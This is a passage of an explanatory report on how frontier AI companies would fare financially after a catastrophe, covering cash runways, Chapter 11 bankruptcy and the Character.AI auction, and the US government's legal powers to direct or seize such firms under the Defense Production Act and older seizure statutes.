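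The cash-burning company's total monthly costs are OpenAI's monthly revenue in the third quarter plus its expected monthly cash burn after March. The split between computing, payroll and other costs is a guess, but it doesn't affect the answer. As a check, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, or $3.6 billion a month, compared with a monthly cash burn of $4.6 billion. Spending on construction and equipment probably explains much of the gap.

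The result for the cash-rich company overstates how long its money would last, because it leaves out the rise in Anthropic's computing bill, which is due to reach nearly $10 billion a month after the first year. With that increase, the money would last about 39 months if revenue fell by 30% and 28 months if it fell by 80%. In a Taiwan war, though, many of the new data centers wouldn't open on time and Anthropic wouldn't owe rent on them, so the true figure would probably fall between the original result and these lower ones.

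Anthropic could also cancel some contracts. Your AI Reference reported in June that one deal with SpaceX cost $1.25 billion a month and that either side could end it on 90 days' notice. If the $5.9 billion includes that deal, canceling it would extend the 38 months to almost four years. SpaceX could also use the clause to take its chips back.

The cash-burning company would run out of cash in about 22 months even if it lost no revenue. Its planned spending is a bigger danger than a fall in revenue. OpenAI's forecasts for 2027 imply spending of about $145 billion, or $12 billion a month, and at that rate its money would last only nine or ten months whether or not revenue fell. It would surely cut back, but it would have to start quickly.

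The neocloud is the most fragile of the three, since one large tenant's default could cause the whole drop in revenue at once. Refinancing could be even more urgent. If a $1.5 billion loan came due in the first month and nobody would renew it, the neocloud's money would last six months instead of twelve in the mild case, and two instead of four in the severe one.

### Could a company get at its cash?

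At the end of June, only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash than Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). A company with that much money can't safely leave it all in a bank account, since federal insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Large companies usually spread their cash across bank deposits, Treasury bills, money-market funds and short-term corporate debt.

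A company can lose access to money held in bank deposits, money-market funds or Treasury bills. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the streaming company Roku had about a quarter of its cash there. Regulators guaranteed all the deposits two days later, but they didn't have to. In September 2008 a large money-market fund, the Reserve Primary Fund, stopped paying investors who wanted to withdraw, and some waited months for their money. Treasury bills are safer because the Fed can buy them or lend against them, but a company still needs a working bank to turn them into cash for wages and rent.

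Physical damage from the attacks of September 11, 2001 cut communications at the Bank of New York, which handled a large share of trading in government bonds, and payments backed up across the financial system. The Fed lent banks about $45 billion the next day so they could keep making payments. The stock exchange reopened on September 17.

The government might also close the banks itself, as President Franklin Roosevelt did for about a week in March 1933. Anthropic could survive a delay like that if its suppliers were willing to wait for payment, but a neocloud with a loan payment due that week might not.

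In a financial shock, a company could probably access most of its cash within days or weeks. Partial destruction would make this much less certain, especially if New York or Washington were hit.

Governments sometimes respond to a crisis by letting debtors postpone payments, as Britain did for many debtors in August 1914. A similar rule today could save OpenAI by letting it delay payments for computing. It would ruin a neocloud that depends on those payments, unless the neocloud could also postpone payments on its own loans. The rule might also let AI companies' customers pay late.

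### A catastrophe could also bring in money

All of this assumes that revenue falls, but a war might raise it, because the military would want AI for intelligence work, logistics, cyber defense and weapons design. But military spending on these companies would start from a low base. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic alone now takes in about $200 million every day.

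If Anthropic and OpenAI both lost 80% of their revenue, replacing the lost revenue would cost about $86 billion a year. That is less than a tenth of the American defense budget, and a government fighting a major war could pay it.

The companies wouldn't need many new chips to do this work. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, by Kahn's count. It could stop training new models and use much of that capacity for the government.

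A pandemic might also increase demand. Zoom's revenue more than quadrupled in the year to January 2021, because people who couldn't meet in person still had work to do. AI could do some of the work of people who were ill or isolating, and help researchers look for treatments. But a much deadlier disease than Covid-19 might cut off the power or leave most people unable to work, which Covid-19 didn't do.

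Credit could come back as well. In 2020 Congress gave the Treasury $454 billion, mainly to back the Fed's emergency lending, and in another crisis officials could write the rules so that AI companies qualified. Whether OpenAI got a loan would then be partly a political decision. Anthropic could wait a year or two for credit to return, but OpenAI would probably need it within a year, and a neocloud within a few months. A recovery as fast as the one in 2020 would be soon enough for all three, but that shock left the financial system's buildings, staff and computers largely intact.

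### Money may fail before factories do

After a large nuclear attack, the formula might not mean anything, because it assumes that a dollar still buys something and that somebody will enforce a contract. Cold War researchers who studied this problem worried that either assumption could fail.

In *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment expected survivors to waste much of what was left. People would hide their stocks of goods for fear of confiscation. Workers might refuse to live near a surviving factory if there was no housing for their families. Ownership of some assets would be "hopelessly confused", so people would have little reason to invest in them or even repair them. The country might also break up into regions that fought each other.

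Ownership of a data center would be especially confusing. The land might belong to one company, the building to another, and the chips to a special-purpose vehicle with lenders in New York, while the tenant might be in San Francisco. If New York and San Francisco were gone, it would be hard to say who should pay for a new transformer, or who had the right to sell the chips to somebody who could use them.

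*Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (Winter, 1963), a study for the RAND Corporation, treated reorganizing the economy and making it viable as the same problem. Putting the surviving resources to good use solved that problem only if the solution was permanent. A country might get its factories running and still fail if it used up its food and fuel before it could produce more. The Office of Technology Assessment described this as a race to restore production before the stocks ran out. AI companies would have little claim on those stocks unless AI could help the country produce more.

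Hirshleifer (1965), however, argued in *Economic Recovery* that history gave no reason for pessimism about eventual recovery, though he expected a period of hardship first. Germany after 1945 offers evidence for both views. Much of its industrial machinery had survived the bombing, yet production stayed far below its prewar level for years, partly because people didn't trust the money. Cigarettes served as currency in many places. After the western zones introduced a new currency in June 1948, goods reappeared in shop windows almost immediately, and a long boom followed.

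Germany had help from abroad, though, and smoke hadn't blocked the sun and ruined its harvests. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that predicting an economy after a nuclear war is far harder than predicting one in peacetime, which economists already do badly.

Even Hirshleifer's kind of recovery might come too late for the shareholders of an AI company. West Germans waited three years for money they could trust. AI chips may have a useful life of only about five years, so by the time courts and banks were working again, whoever had kept any surviving chips running would have taken most of their value.

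## What happens to an AI company that cannot pay its bills?

Many American companies that can't pay their debts close or settle with their creditors without filing for bankruptcy. Those that do file mostly use Chapter 7 or Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. In Chapter 7, a trustee closes the company and sells what it owns. In Chapter 11, the company keeps operating while it cuts its debts or looks for a buyer. An AI company would almost certainly choose Chapter 11, because its models earn money only while somebody is running them. It would have to file well before it ran out of cash, since a bankrupt company still has to pay its staff, lawyers and electricity bills.

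### How Chapter 11 would work

Suppose a war closes the markets, and an AI company has $8 billion left but has promised its suppliers $10 billion a year for computing for the next ten years. As soon as it files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, an automatic stay requires creditors to stop collecting old debts, foreclosing and repossessing property, according to Justia's *The Automatic Stay in Chapter 11*. Chambers' *Insolvency 2025* (2025) explains that the stay is meant to prevent a run on the company's assets. A lender with a claim on some of the company's chips can't repossess them unless the judge grants an exception. The stay generally doesn't stop the government from enforcing safety rules and other regulations.

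The company's managers normally stay in charge, but they have to run it for the benefit of its creditors, who come before the shareholders. In practice, this means getting as much money as possible, so a bidder who promised to keep the company's safety commitments could lose to one who offered more.

The stay covers only debts from before the filing, and the company has to pay in full for whatever it uses afterward. Courts usually make a supplier deliver under an existing contract but rarely make it give credit, according to Shumaker's *Business Bankruptcy* (2021). A cloud provider might therefore have to keep the servers running, but it could demand payment in advance. If no revenue came in, the computing bill alone, at $10 billion a year, would use up the company's $8 billion in less than ten months.

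The company needs to get out of computing contracts quickly. Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code lets it keep or cancel most unfinished contracts and leases if the judge agrees. Canceling counts as a breach, so the supplier can claim damages. But the supplier normally has to share what is left with the other unsecured creditors, who have no claim on particular property, and they may get only a few cents on the dollar.

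The size of the claim depends on the kind of contract. According to Barnes Walker's *Section 365*, a landlord's damages are capped at one year's rent or 15% of what remains on the lease, whichever is greater, up to three years' rent. If the company canceled data center leases with $60 billion of rent due evenly over the next ten years, the landlords could claim $9 billion. The cap is for real estate, so it probably wouldn't cover a contract to rent chips. If the $60 billion were for chips, and the suppliers could rent them to new customers at half the price, they could claim $30 billion. At ten cents on the dollar, the company would pay $3 billion to get out of the $60 billion commitment.

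Bankruptcy would therefore greatly reduce the burden of Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments. Most of the loss would fall on the companies that own the data centers and on their lenders.

Suppliers can use the same rule. A bankrupt neocloud could ask to cancel a contract to supply Anthropic at an old, low price, then rent the same chips to someone else for more. In a Taiwan war, when chips would be scarce, an AI company with plenty of cash might lose computing capacity because its supplier had gone bankrupt.

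The company would probably need a new loan to get through bankruptcy. Few lenders want to lend to a bankrupt company, so the judge can let a new loan rank ahead of older debts. In extreme cases, according to DailyDAC, the new lender can get a claim on the company's assets that ranks ahead of existing lenders' claims. ABI's *The Life Cycle of a Chapter 11 Debtor Through the Debtors Eyes* notes that the new lender may be one of the old ones. Amazon or Google could fund Anthropic's bankruptcy this way. Such lenders often set a deadline for selling the company.

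A sale would normally take place under Section 363, which lets a buyer take the assets "free and clear" of the seller's old debts. The alternative is a reorganization plan, in which creditors typically give up some of their claims in return for shares, and the AI company survives under new owners. Its biggest creditors might well be the cloud providers whose contracts it had just canceled, so those providers could end up owning it.

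### What is there to sell?

A bankrupt frontier AI company's most valuable asset would probably be its model weights. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues) warns that a bankrupt company can sell only what it owns. Many AI businesses own very little, because they pay for access to someone else's model or have adapted one under a license they can't transfer. OpenAI and Anthropic build their own models, so they would have a much better claim to what they were selling.

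The main legal risk in buying a failed AI company's models comes from their training data. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* raises the question of whether a model is still legal to use if a publisher withdraws its license for the data behind it, which no court has settled. A free-and-clear sale protects the buyer from many claims over what the old company did, but perhaps not from a copyright claim over how the buyer uses the model. These doubts would normally lower the price, but after a catastrophe, a buyer who badly needed the model would probably worry about them later.

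Buyers might also want the company's internal records. Spencer Fane mentions chat archives, code repositories and human feedback on a model's answers, all of which other developers could use for training. At a frontier AI company, the records would also describe how staff built the current model and what they planned to try next. A rival might value that information more than the model's weights, which would soon be outdated as newer models came out.

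Most of the chips belong to other companies or serve as collateral for loans. If a special-purpose vehicle owns them, they normally aren't part of the AI company's bankruptcy. The chips also lose value quickly. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, said that a generation of chips is productive for two to three years, perhaps five or six. If the chips are productive for three years, a year in court takes up a third of that time.

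A failed AI company's contracts to use other firms' chips could be worth more than the few chips it owns. Spencer Fane counts unexpired computing contracts among such a company's most valuable assets. A buyer can often take over a contract by paying what is overdue and showing that it can make future payments. In a chip shortage, a contract at last year's price would be well below the market rate.

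Customer contracts would be worth less than the company's revenue suggests, since many customers can leave with little notice. The company can't sell its staff, and the bankruptcy stay that restrains creditors doesn't stop researchers from quitting immediately.

### The Character.AI auction

Character.AI lost its most valuable people two years before its bankruptcy. The company runs chatbots that play characters, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. Google rehired the company's two founders in 2024 in a deal worth $2.7 billion, Futurism reported. Character.AI then stopped developing its own models and relied on open-source ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

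Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Families had sued it, saying its chatbots had pushed children toward suicide and self-harm. The company told the court that legal costs had contributed to its failure but that its business was unsustainable even without them. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set the auction for December 1, with Disney as the opening bidder for some of the assets.

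A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.ai's main platform, including the brand, apps and AI models. Its bid was more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for some of Character.ai's legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of its intellectual property. The two bids total about 5% of Character.ai's 2023 valuation and about 2% of the value of the Google deal.

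The winning bidder had existed for less than three weeks. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). That level of scrutiny may be enough for a chatbot app, but the sale of a frontier model would call for much more. Ordinary bankruptcy procedure doesn't require a bidder to show that it can protect the model's weights from theft.

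Most of the argument was about users' private chats. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The buyer would not have had to delete anyone's data on request. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had proposed nine conditions, but the company's draft contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

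The states and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, also asked for a privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but didn't require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). An ombudsman could have advised the court but not vetoed the sale. By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia had objected, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026).

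They got part of what they wanted. The terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) exclude the accounts and data of users under 18 from the sale, but include adults' chats so that adults can keep using the platform. The judge is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

Character.AI went from filing to auction in 50 days, and its service kept running. But it no longer built its own models, and its bidders had money to spend. A frontier AI company would be far larger, and after a catastrophe it might come up for sale when hardly anyone could afford it.

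### Who could buy a failed frontier company?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be the obvious bidders for Anthropic. They already run its models in their data centers, so they could take over without moving much. Each would also have empty capacity if Anthropic disappeared. If nobody else wanted to rent Google's chips, for example, running Anthropic's models on them would cost Google little more than electricity and wages. An outside buyer would have to pay rent as well, so Google could afford to bid more.

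A hyperscaler might not need much cash to buy a failed AI company's assets, because a lender with a claim on particular assets can normally bid the unpaid debt instead of money. The hyperscaler could also hire the researchers and license the weights before any bankruptcy, much as Google did with Character.AI in 2024. The Compute Law Blog describes how creditors might later get such a deal reversed if the AI company was already insolvent and the price was too low. A reversal could recover some money, but it wouldn't bring back the researchers.

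Antitrust law might be an obstacle to a large company buying a failing AI company, though perhaps not for long. In Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (2026), Scherer finds that American regulators often encourage large companies to take over struggling ones in a crisis, too quickly to think much about competition. He calls such mergers covert bailouts, a term he takes from the law professor Cheryl Block. The government suspends its usual rules to save a company, but no payment appears in the budget.

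Another company would probably absorb an AI company that cannot pay its bills before the government nationalized it. A merger needs no vote in Congress and no public money. The models would keep running under an owner that already sells to the government, so officials busy with a war would have one less problem.

A foreign buyer is less likely. A sovereign wealth fund from the Gulf might have money when American firms didn't, but the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review the purchase, and the president can block it on national security grounds, even if a bankruptcy judge has approved it. When the Chinese company Wanxiang won the auction for A123 Systems, a bankrupt battery maker, in December 2012, it still needed the committee's clearance, and another firm bought A123's military business. The US government might accept a Gulf fund as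 a minority investor in a frontier AI company, but it would not accept a Chinese bid, especially during a war over Taiwan.

The hyperscalers might be unable to absorb a failing AI company if they were in trouble too. After capital investment, Microsoft has little more cash left each year than OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. Microsoft could cut OpenAI's research after buying it, but would still take on large losses while its own customers were cutting back.

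Several companies might also come up for sale at once. If OpenAI, CoreWeave and a dozen smaller data center owners all filed for bankruptcy within a few months, the firms that knew how to use their assets would be short of money for the same reasons. The assets would sell for far less than they could earn later, which economists call a fire sale. The federal government might be the only bidder left with money. It could buy a company outright, or lend it enough to get through bankruptcy and attach conditions, as it did with General Motors in 2009.

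### The case against a rescue

Scherer would let failing AI companies go bankrupt. The government has some reason to rescue a big bank, because in a bankruptcy other people's money is stuck there, possibly for years, but OpenAI doesn't hold people's savings. It also employs far fewer people than General Motors did in 2008, roughly 4,000 by Scherer's figure compared with 242,000. Chapter 11 gives an AI company that is sound but short of cash time to recover. Public money would only delay the failure of an unsound one, which might need another rescue within a few years because chips lose value so quickly.

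He also considers a war or some other outside shock hitting the industry before its own finances bring it down. He calls this the "lucky recession" because the companies could then blame events beyond their control, but he would still refuse to help them. The airlines had about as good an excuse as possible after September 11, 2001, and Congress bailed them out. Over the next several years, nearly every major airline still went bankrupt, sold itself to a larger rival, or both.

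Scherer also opposes letting the tech giants buy OpenAI, Anthropic or the neoclouds in a fire sale. He would spend public money on workers, retirees, insurance policyholders and the customers of utilities that had borrowed to build power plants for AI. He would ban circular deals that inflate earnings, and require large private companies to disclose as much as public ones. He would also make cloud computing a public utility, under separate ownership from AI. Vanderbilt Law School has published a similar proposal for Congress to separate AI models from data centers and hardware.

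Scherer's description of the AI industry as wildly unprofitable has dated quickly, since Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. He also denies that generative AI is strategically important. He notes that the American military used Anthropic's models to rank targets in the Iran war, but thinks they are too unreliable for this. He may be right, but a government using them in a war probably wouldn't let their maker shut down.

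If the government turned away the tech giants and foreign investors, the only buyers left would be smaller American investors, the creditors and the state. In a panic, the smaller investors would have little money, and the largest creditors would probably be the tech giants. A government that followed Scherer's advice on mergers might therefore end up owning an AI company because nobody else could buy it.

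A more serious objection is that bankruptcy could weaken security. Scherer treats the failure of an AI company mainly as a financial loss, which a bankruptcy court can handle. But weights are easy to copy, and managers with a duty to creditors could raise more by licensing them to several buyers than by selling them to one. Character.AI is doing something similar by licensing intellectual property to Disney and selling the platform to another buyer. Each buyer of a frontier model would have a copy to protect. If the money ran out and the case moved to Chapter 7, the security staff might lose their jobs with everyone else, and researchers could take what they knew to other countries.

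The government could prevent much of this by lending the company enough to pay for security, a small technical staff and some computing while the court looked for a buyer. The shareholders could still lose everything, so Scherer's worry about rewarding reckless bets would mostly not apply.

### If the courts aren't working

Bankruptcy needs a judge who can hear the creditors, bidders who can move money, and someone who can stop lenders from seizing the company's chips without the court's permission. Only a financial shock would reliably leave all three in place. During Covid-19, bankruptcy courts kept working largely by holding hearings by phone and video.

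After partial destruction, a court in Delaware might be open while a lender's records in New York were gone. If the government was already rationing electricity, even an auction as fast as Character.AI's could be too slow, because officials would have decided which data centers got power weeks before a judge decided who owned the models. In a general collapse, there would probably be no bankruptcy court to file in.

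## What powers would the US government have to direct or seize an AI company?

Under existing law, the president can make an AI company serve the government before its other customers. Taking the company from its owners would be much harder. Two older statutes let the government occupy a plant whose owner won't fill a defense order, but neither mentions software. No current law clearly allows the government to seize a frontier model or the shares that control its maker. Congress could pass such a law within days of an attack if it could still meet.

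### Is the Defense Production Act in force?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that the president could direct industry toward defense work. Most of the Act is temporary. As of early December 2026, those provisions are in force but due to expire on December 11. A stopgap spending law extended them from September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026).

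Congress will probably renew the Defense Production Act again, because presidents of both parties use it. President Trump invoked it in October to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). But the Act sometimes lapses. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists gaps from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the whole Gulf War, and from October to November 2025.

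The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that a few sections of the act never expire. They include the sections on liability, industry agreements and foreign investment. If the rest lapsed, the president would lose the power to give orders and make loans under the act.

### Orders, money and information

Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to give government orders priority. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for 40% of Anthropic's computing capacity, Anthropic would have to fill that order first and divide the remaining 60% among its other customers. It would also have to pass the priority on to its suppliers, so Amazon would have to provide the chips needed for the order before serving its other tenants. The government could therefore use Amazon's chips without seizing anything. Willfully refusing such an order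 is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is negligible for a company this size, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. In a chip shortage, officials could give half of the country's AI computing to the military, a quarter to hospitals and none to video games. Presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War, when the government rationed aluminum and copper.

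The Act sets some limits. The president can control how a material is distributed across the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. The president also needs Congress's agreement to impose price controls under the Act. A bill that would extend the Act to 2031 would allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41–0. A nuclear attack, a great-power war or a severe pandemic would easily meet that condition.

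Under Title III, the government can lend to companies, guarantee their loans, or promise to buy what they make. A frontier AI company might qualify as a supplier of something essential to defense, but the Title III fund is small compared with such a company's expenses. The fund can carry over only $750 million of uncommitted money from year to year, which would pay for less than four days of Anthropic's computing. Congress can add more, as it did in 2021 with $10 billion for the pandemic. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for the 2027 fiscal year. Even if all of that went to Anthropic instead of to missiles and minerals, it would pay for only about five months of the company's computing.

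Under Title III, the government must normally notify Congress of loans above $50 million, and purchases above that amount require a law passed by Congress. The president can waive the notice for loans in a national emergency. The pending bill would remove that waiver and set rules for using the Act to buy shares in companies. Title III is therefore one way for the government to become a part-owner of a company without seizing it.

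Among other powers, Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to provide information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to make AI companies report on their training runs, their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. That order has since been revoked, but a later president could issue a similar one. Officials planning a takeover would want to know where the weights are, who can access them and how many chips each company controls. Title VII is probably the quickest legal way to find out.

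Title VII also lets competitors make agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. The president must first find that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense" or its preparedness programs. Trump made a finding in those words in June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, though it concerned munitions and supply chains. In a Taiwan war, AI companies could use such an agreement to share scarce chips or take over the work of a data center that a missile had hit.

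The Act also protects companies from liability for complying with an order under it. A bank that lost computing capacity because Anthropic was filling a Pentagon order would have trouble suing Anthropic for it.

Title II of the original Act also let the president requisition property for defense. Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with the titles on wages and prices, labor disputes and consumer credit. Under the current Act, the president can require a company to work for the government but can't take its property.

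### Can the government order a different model?

A priority order is simplest when the government wants what the company already sells. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued that the Pentagon's legal position is strong if it wants the same Claude model as everybody else, only sooner, and he distinguished this from more ambitious demands. The government regularly places orders of this kind, including for software.

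The Pentagon might instead want Claude without the contract terms that forbid its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government would argue that this is an existing product on different terms, because the weights are the same. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of what it sells, and that it doesn't offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone. By default, federal rules let a company reject an order for a product it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The Act also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording slightly favors the government.

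A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety training would be harder to defend, because the result looks like a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, notes that some agencies believe they can order products a company doesn't normally make. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant this power clearly, and it didn't. The Supreme Court has also become skeptical of presidents who claim very large powers under vague laws.

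The government's best reply is that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. That gives it a stronger case than the FBI had in 2016, when it used a much older and vaguer law to try to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. Forcing a company to retrain a model to change its values might also violate the First Amendment if choosing those values is a form of expression, but courts haven't settled this.

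An order for the existing model might not get the Pentagon what it wants. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier lab, imagines the government winning access to Claude on its own terms but finding that the model refuses some of the work. Those refusals come from training, so changing the contract doesn't remove them. The Pentagon would again have to demand a changed model, which is the demand with the weakest legal support.

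A company that objected would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which a judge can do within days. Judges might be much less willing to suspend an order after a catastrophe. Rozenshtein also points out that the threat of an order may be enough, since the government gets what it wants if the company gives in before anyone sues.

### Taking over a plant

Two statutes authorize more than orders. One, Section 3816 of Title 50, dates from the 1948 draft law and lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorized for the armed forces from any company able to produce them. If the company "refuses or fails" to deliver, the president may take immediate possession of its plant, mine or other facility and have a government agency run it. The owner is entitled to fair and just compensation.

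Title 10, the code that governs the military, has a similar provision that goes back to 1916. It applies only in wartime or when war is imminent, but it covers products that a company usually makes or is capable of making, so it could support a broader order than the Defense Production Act. The government has to pay a fair rental for a plant it occupies.

Both laws remain useful when the Defense Production Act lapses. President George H. W. Bush relied on them to keep priority orders going in January 1991, a week before the Gulf War began.

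An AI company could usually avoid a seizure under either law by filling the government's order. A company that has run out of money is at greater risk, because section 3816 also applies to companies that fail to deliver. If OpenAI accepted an order from the Army and then couldn't pay for the computing, the president might be able to occupy its facilities even though it hadn't refused the order.

Section 3816 might not let the government seize much from Anthropic, because it covers only the facilities "of such person", meaning the company that received the order. Anthropic has offices and some equipment, but other companies own most of the data centers it uses. To seize one of those, the government would have to place an order with the owner and wait for it to refuse or fail to fill it. Amazon sells a lot of computing to the Pentagon and would probably fill the order.

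### Emergency economic powers and patents

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, and block transactions involving it, during a national emergency with a foreign cause. After an attack, the president could use it to freeze a Chinese investor's shares in an American AI company, or stop the company from serving customers in China. The president can confiscate property under the act only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part or helped. This power doesn't cover Anthropic's founders or its American shareholders. In early 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the main tariffs Trump had imposed under the act, so judges may be skeptical of another novel use of it.

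A section of the Communications Act allows the government to take control of facilities for wire communication during a war or threat of war, if it compensates their owners. This would probably cover the fiber-optic cables that connect data centers. It is doubtful that the section covers the data centers themselves, since Congress wrote it with telephones and telegraphs in mind.

Patent law lets the government and its authorized contractors use any American patent without permission, and the owner can only sue for money. If Google held a patent on a better way to train models, for example, a government AGI project could use the method immediately. But patents are public, and AI companies keep their weights and most valuable methods secret. The right to use a patented invention doesn't allow the government to enter a company's offices and copy its files.

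### Do these laws reach weights and staff?

The Defense Production Act applies more readily to AI than the plant-seizure laws. Its definition of "materials" includes products and related technical information, and it also covers services. A court could fairly easily conclude that access to Claude is a service that the government may order. Section 3816, one of the plant-seizure laws, refers to articles, materials and plants. The government could argue that weights are an article and a data center is a facility, but it would be asking a judge to stretch a law written for factories and mines.

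An AI company can keep a copy of its model weights after the government has taken one, whereas a steelmaker loses the use of a mill that the government occupies. This could make a seizure less damaging to the AI company, but it also makes the seizure harder to reverse. If a court later ruled against the government, it could order officials to delete their copies, but it would have trouble checking that they had.

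None of these laws can make researchers stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor, so an engineer at a nationalized AI company could resign. Congress could bring back the draft, which ended in 1973, and might design one for people with technical skills. But drafted researchers might not work hard, and Congress could hardly draft those who had already gone home to Canada or France.

jhallard thinks this would eventually defeat a forced takeover. A handful of people make the difference between a leading lab and an average one. Many are already rich, and California law lets them move to a rival at any time. In jhallard's imagined scenario, safety researchers leave first. The company then has to reorganize, investors and customers lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. A model seized on its own would be behind its rivals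 within a few months.

This thought experiment is set in peacetime, with healthy competitors ready to hire anyone who quits. After a catastrophe there might be few such jobs, and without new chips from Taiwan the rivals' models might also improve slowly. The government could also use the seized model to do some of the departed staff's programming. Staff would still have more power over the outcome than the law gives them, especially in the first weeks, when only they would know how to keep the systems running.

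### The steel seizure of 1952

A president might take over an AI company without relying on a statute. Harry Truman tried this with the steel industry during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union had called a strike for April 9, 1952. Truman believed a shutdown would endanger troops in Korea, so on the evening of April 8 he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

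Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief rather than on either of two existing statutes. The requisition power in the Defense Production Act hadn't expired yet, but the government considered it too slow and cumbersome. Section 3816, then four years old, applied only if the government had placed orders, and it hadn't.

On June 2, 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to seize them had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during strikes, and had decided against it. The government returned the mills to their owners, and the steelworkers went on strike.

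Later courts have relied mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought the president's power depended on what Congress had done:

- When Congress has authorized an action, the president's power is at its greatest. A court will rarely stop him unless the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
- When Congress has neither allowed nor forbidden it, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The answer may then depend more on events than on legal theory.
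- When the president goes against what Congress wants, his power is at its weakest. Jackson put the steel seizure here.

If a president seized Anthropic after an attack without using any statute, the company's lawyers would argue that the seizure went against the will of Congress, which had allowed seizure only under particular conditions and had let the general requisition power expire in 1953. The government would reply that Congress in 1953 was thinking about steel and copper, and had never decided anything about AI. If a judge accepted that, the case would fall in the zone of twilight, and the government would have a fair chance of winning while American cities were under attack.

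The president would have a stronger legal case for seizing an AI company after placing a valid order under section 3816 and waiting for the company to refuse or fail to fill it. Congress has authorized seizure in those circumstances, so the dispute would be about whether the law covers an AI company.

The Supreme Court ruled 55 days after Truman seized the mills. A similar delay would matter much more with an AI company, because the government could copy the company's weights on the first day, then move them to its own computers and start training a modified version long before the Court ruled.

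### What could Congress do after an attack?

Congress could remove the obstacle by passing a law. It might authorize the president to take possession of any AI model, data center or controlling share that the defense secretary considered necessary, and promise to compensate the owners later. A seizure under such a law would have the strongest legal footing that Jackson described. The company could still demand payment, and perhaps object to forced retraining, but it would be very unlikely to recover what the government took.

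Congress can act quickly when it is frightened. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor. In 2001, it authorized military force three days after the September 11 attacks, and an airline bailout became law eleven days after them. A bill to seize an AI company could pass as quickly, particularly if the public believed an enemy was about to obtain the company's models.

After partial destruction, Congress might not be able to meet. Each house needs a majority of its members present to do business, though the House counts only living members. If 300 of its 435 members died, 68 of the remaining 135 would be enough, provided they could reach each other. Governors in most states can appoint replacement senators, but new House members must be elected, and federal law gives states up to 49 days to hold those elections after a mass loss of members. A president who needed to direct or seize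 an AI company during those weeks would probably act first and ask Congress for approval afterward.

### What would the government have to pay?

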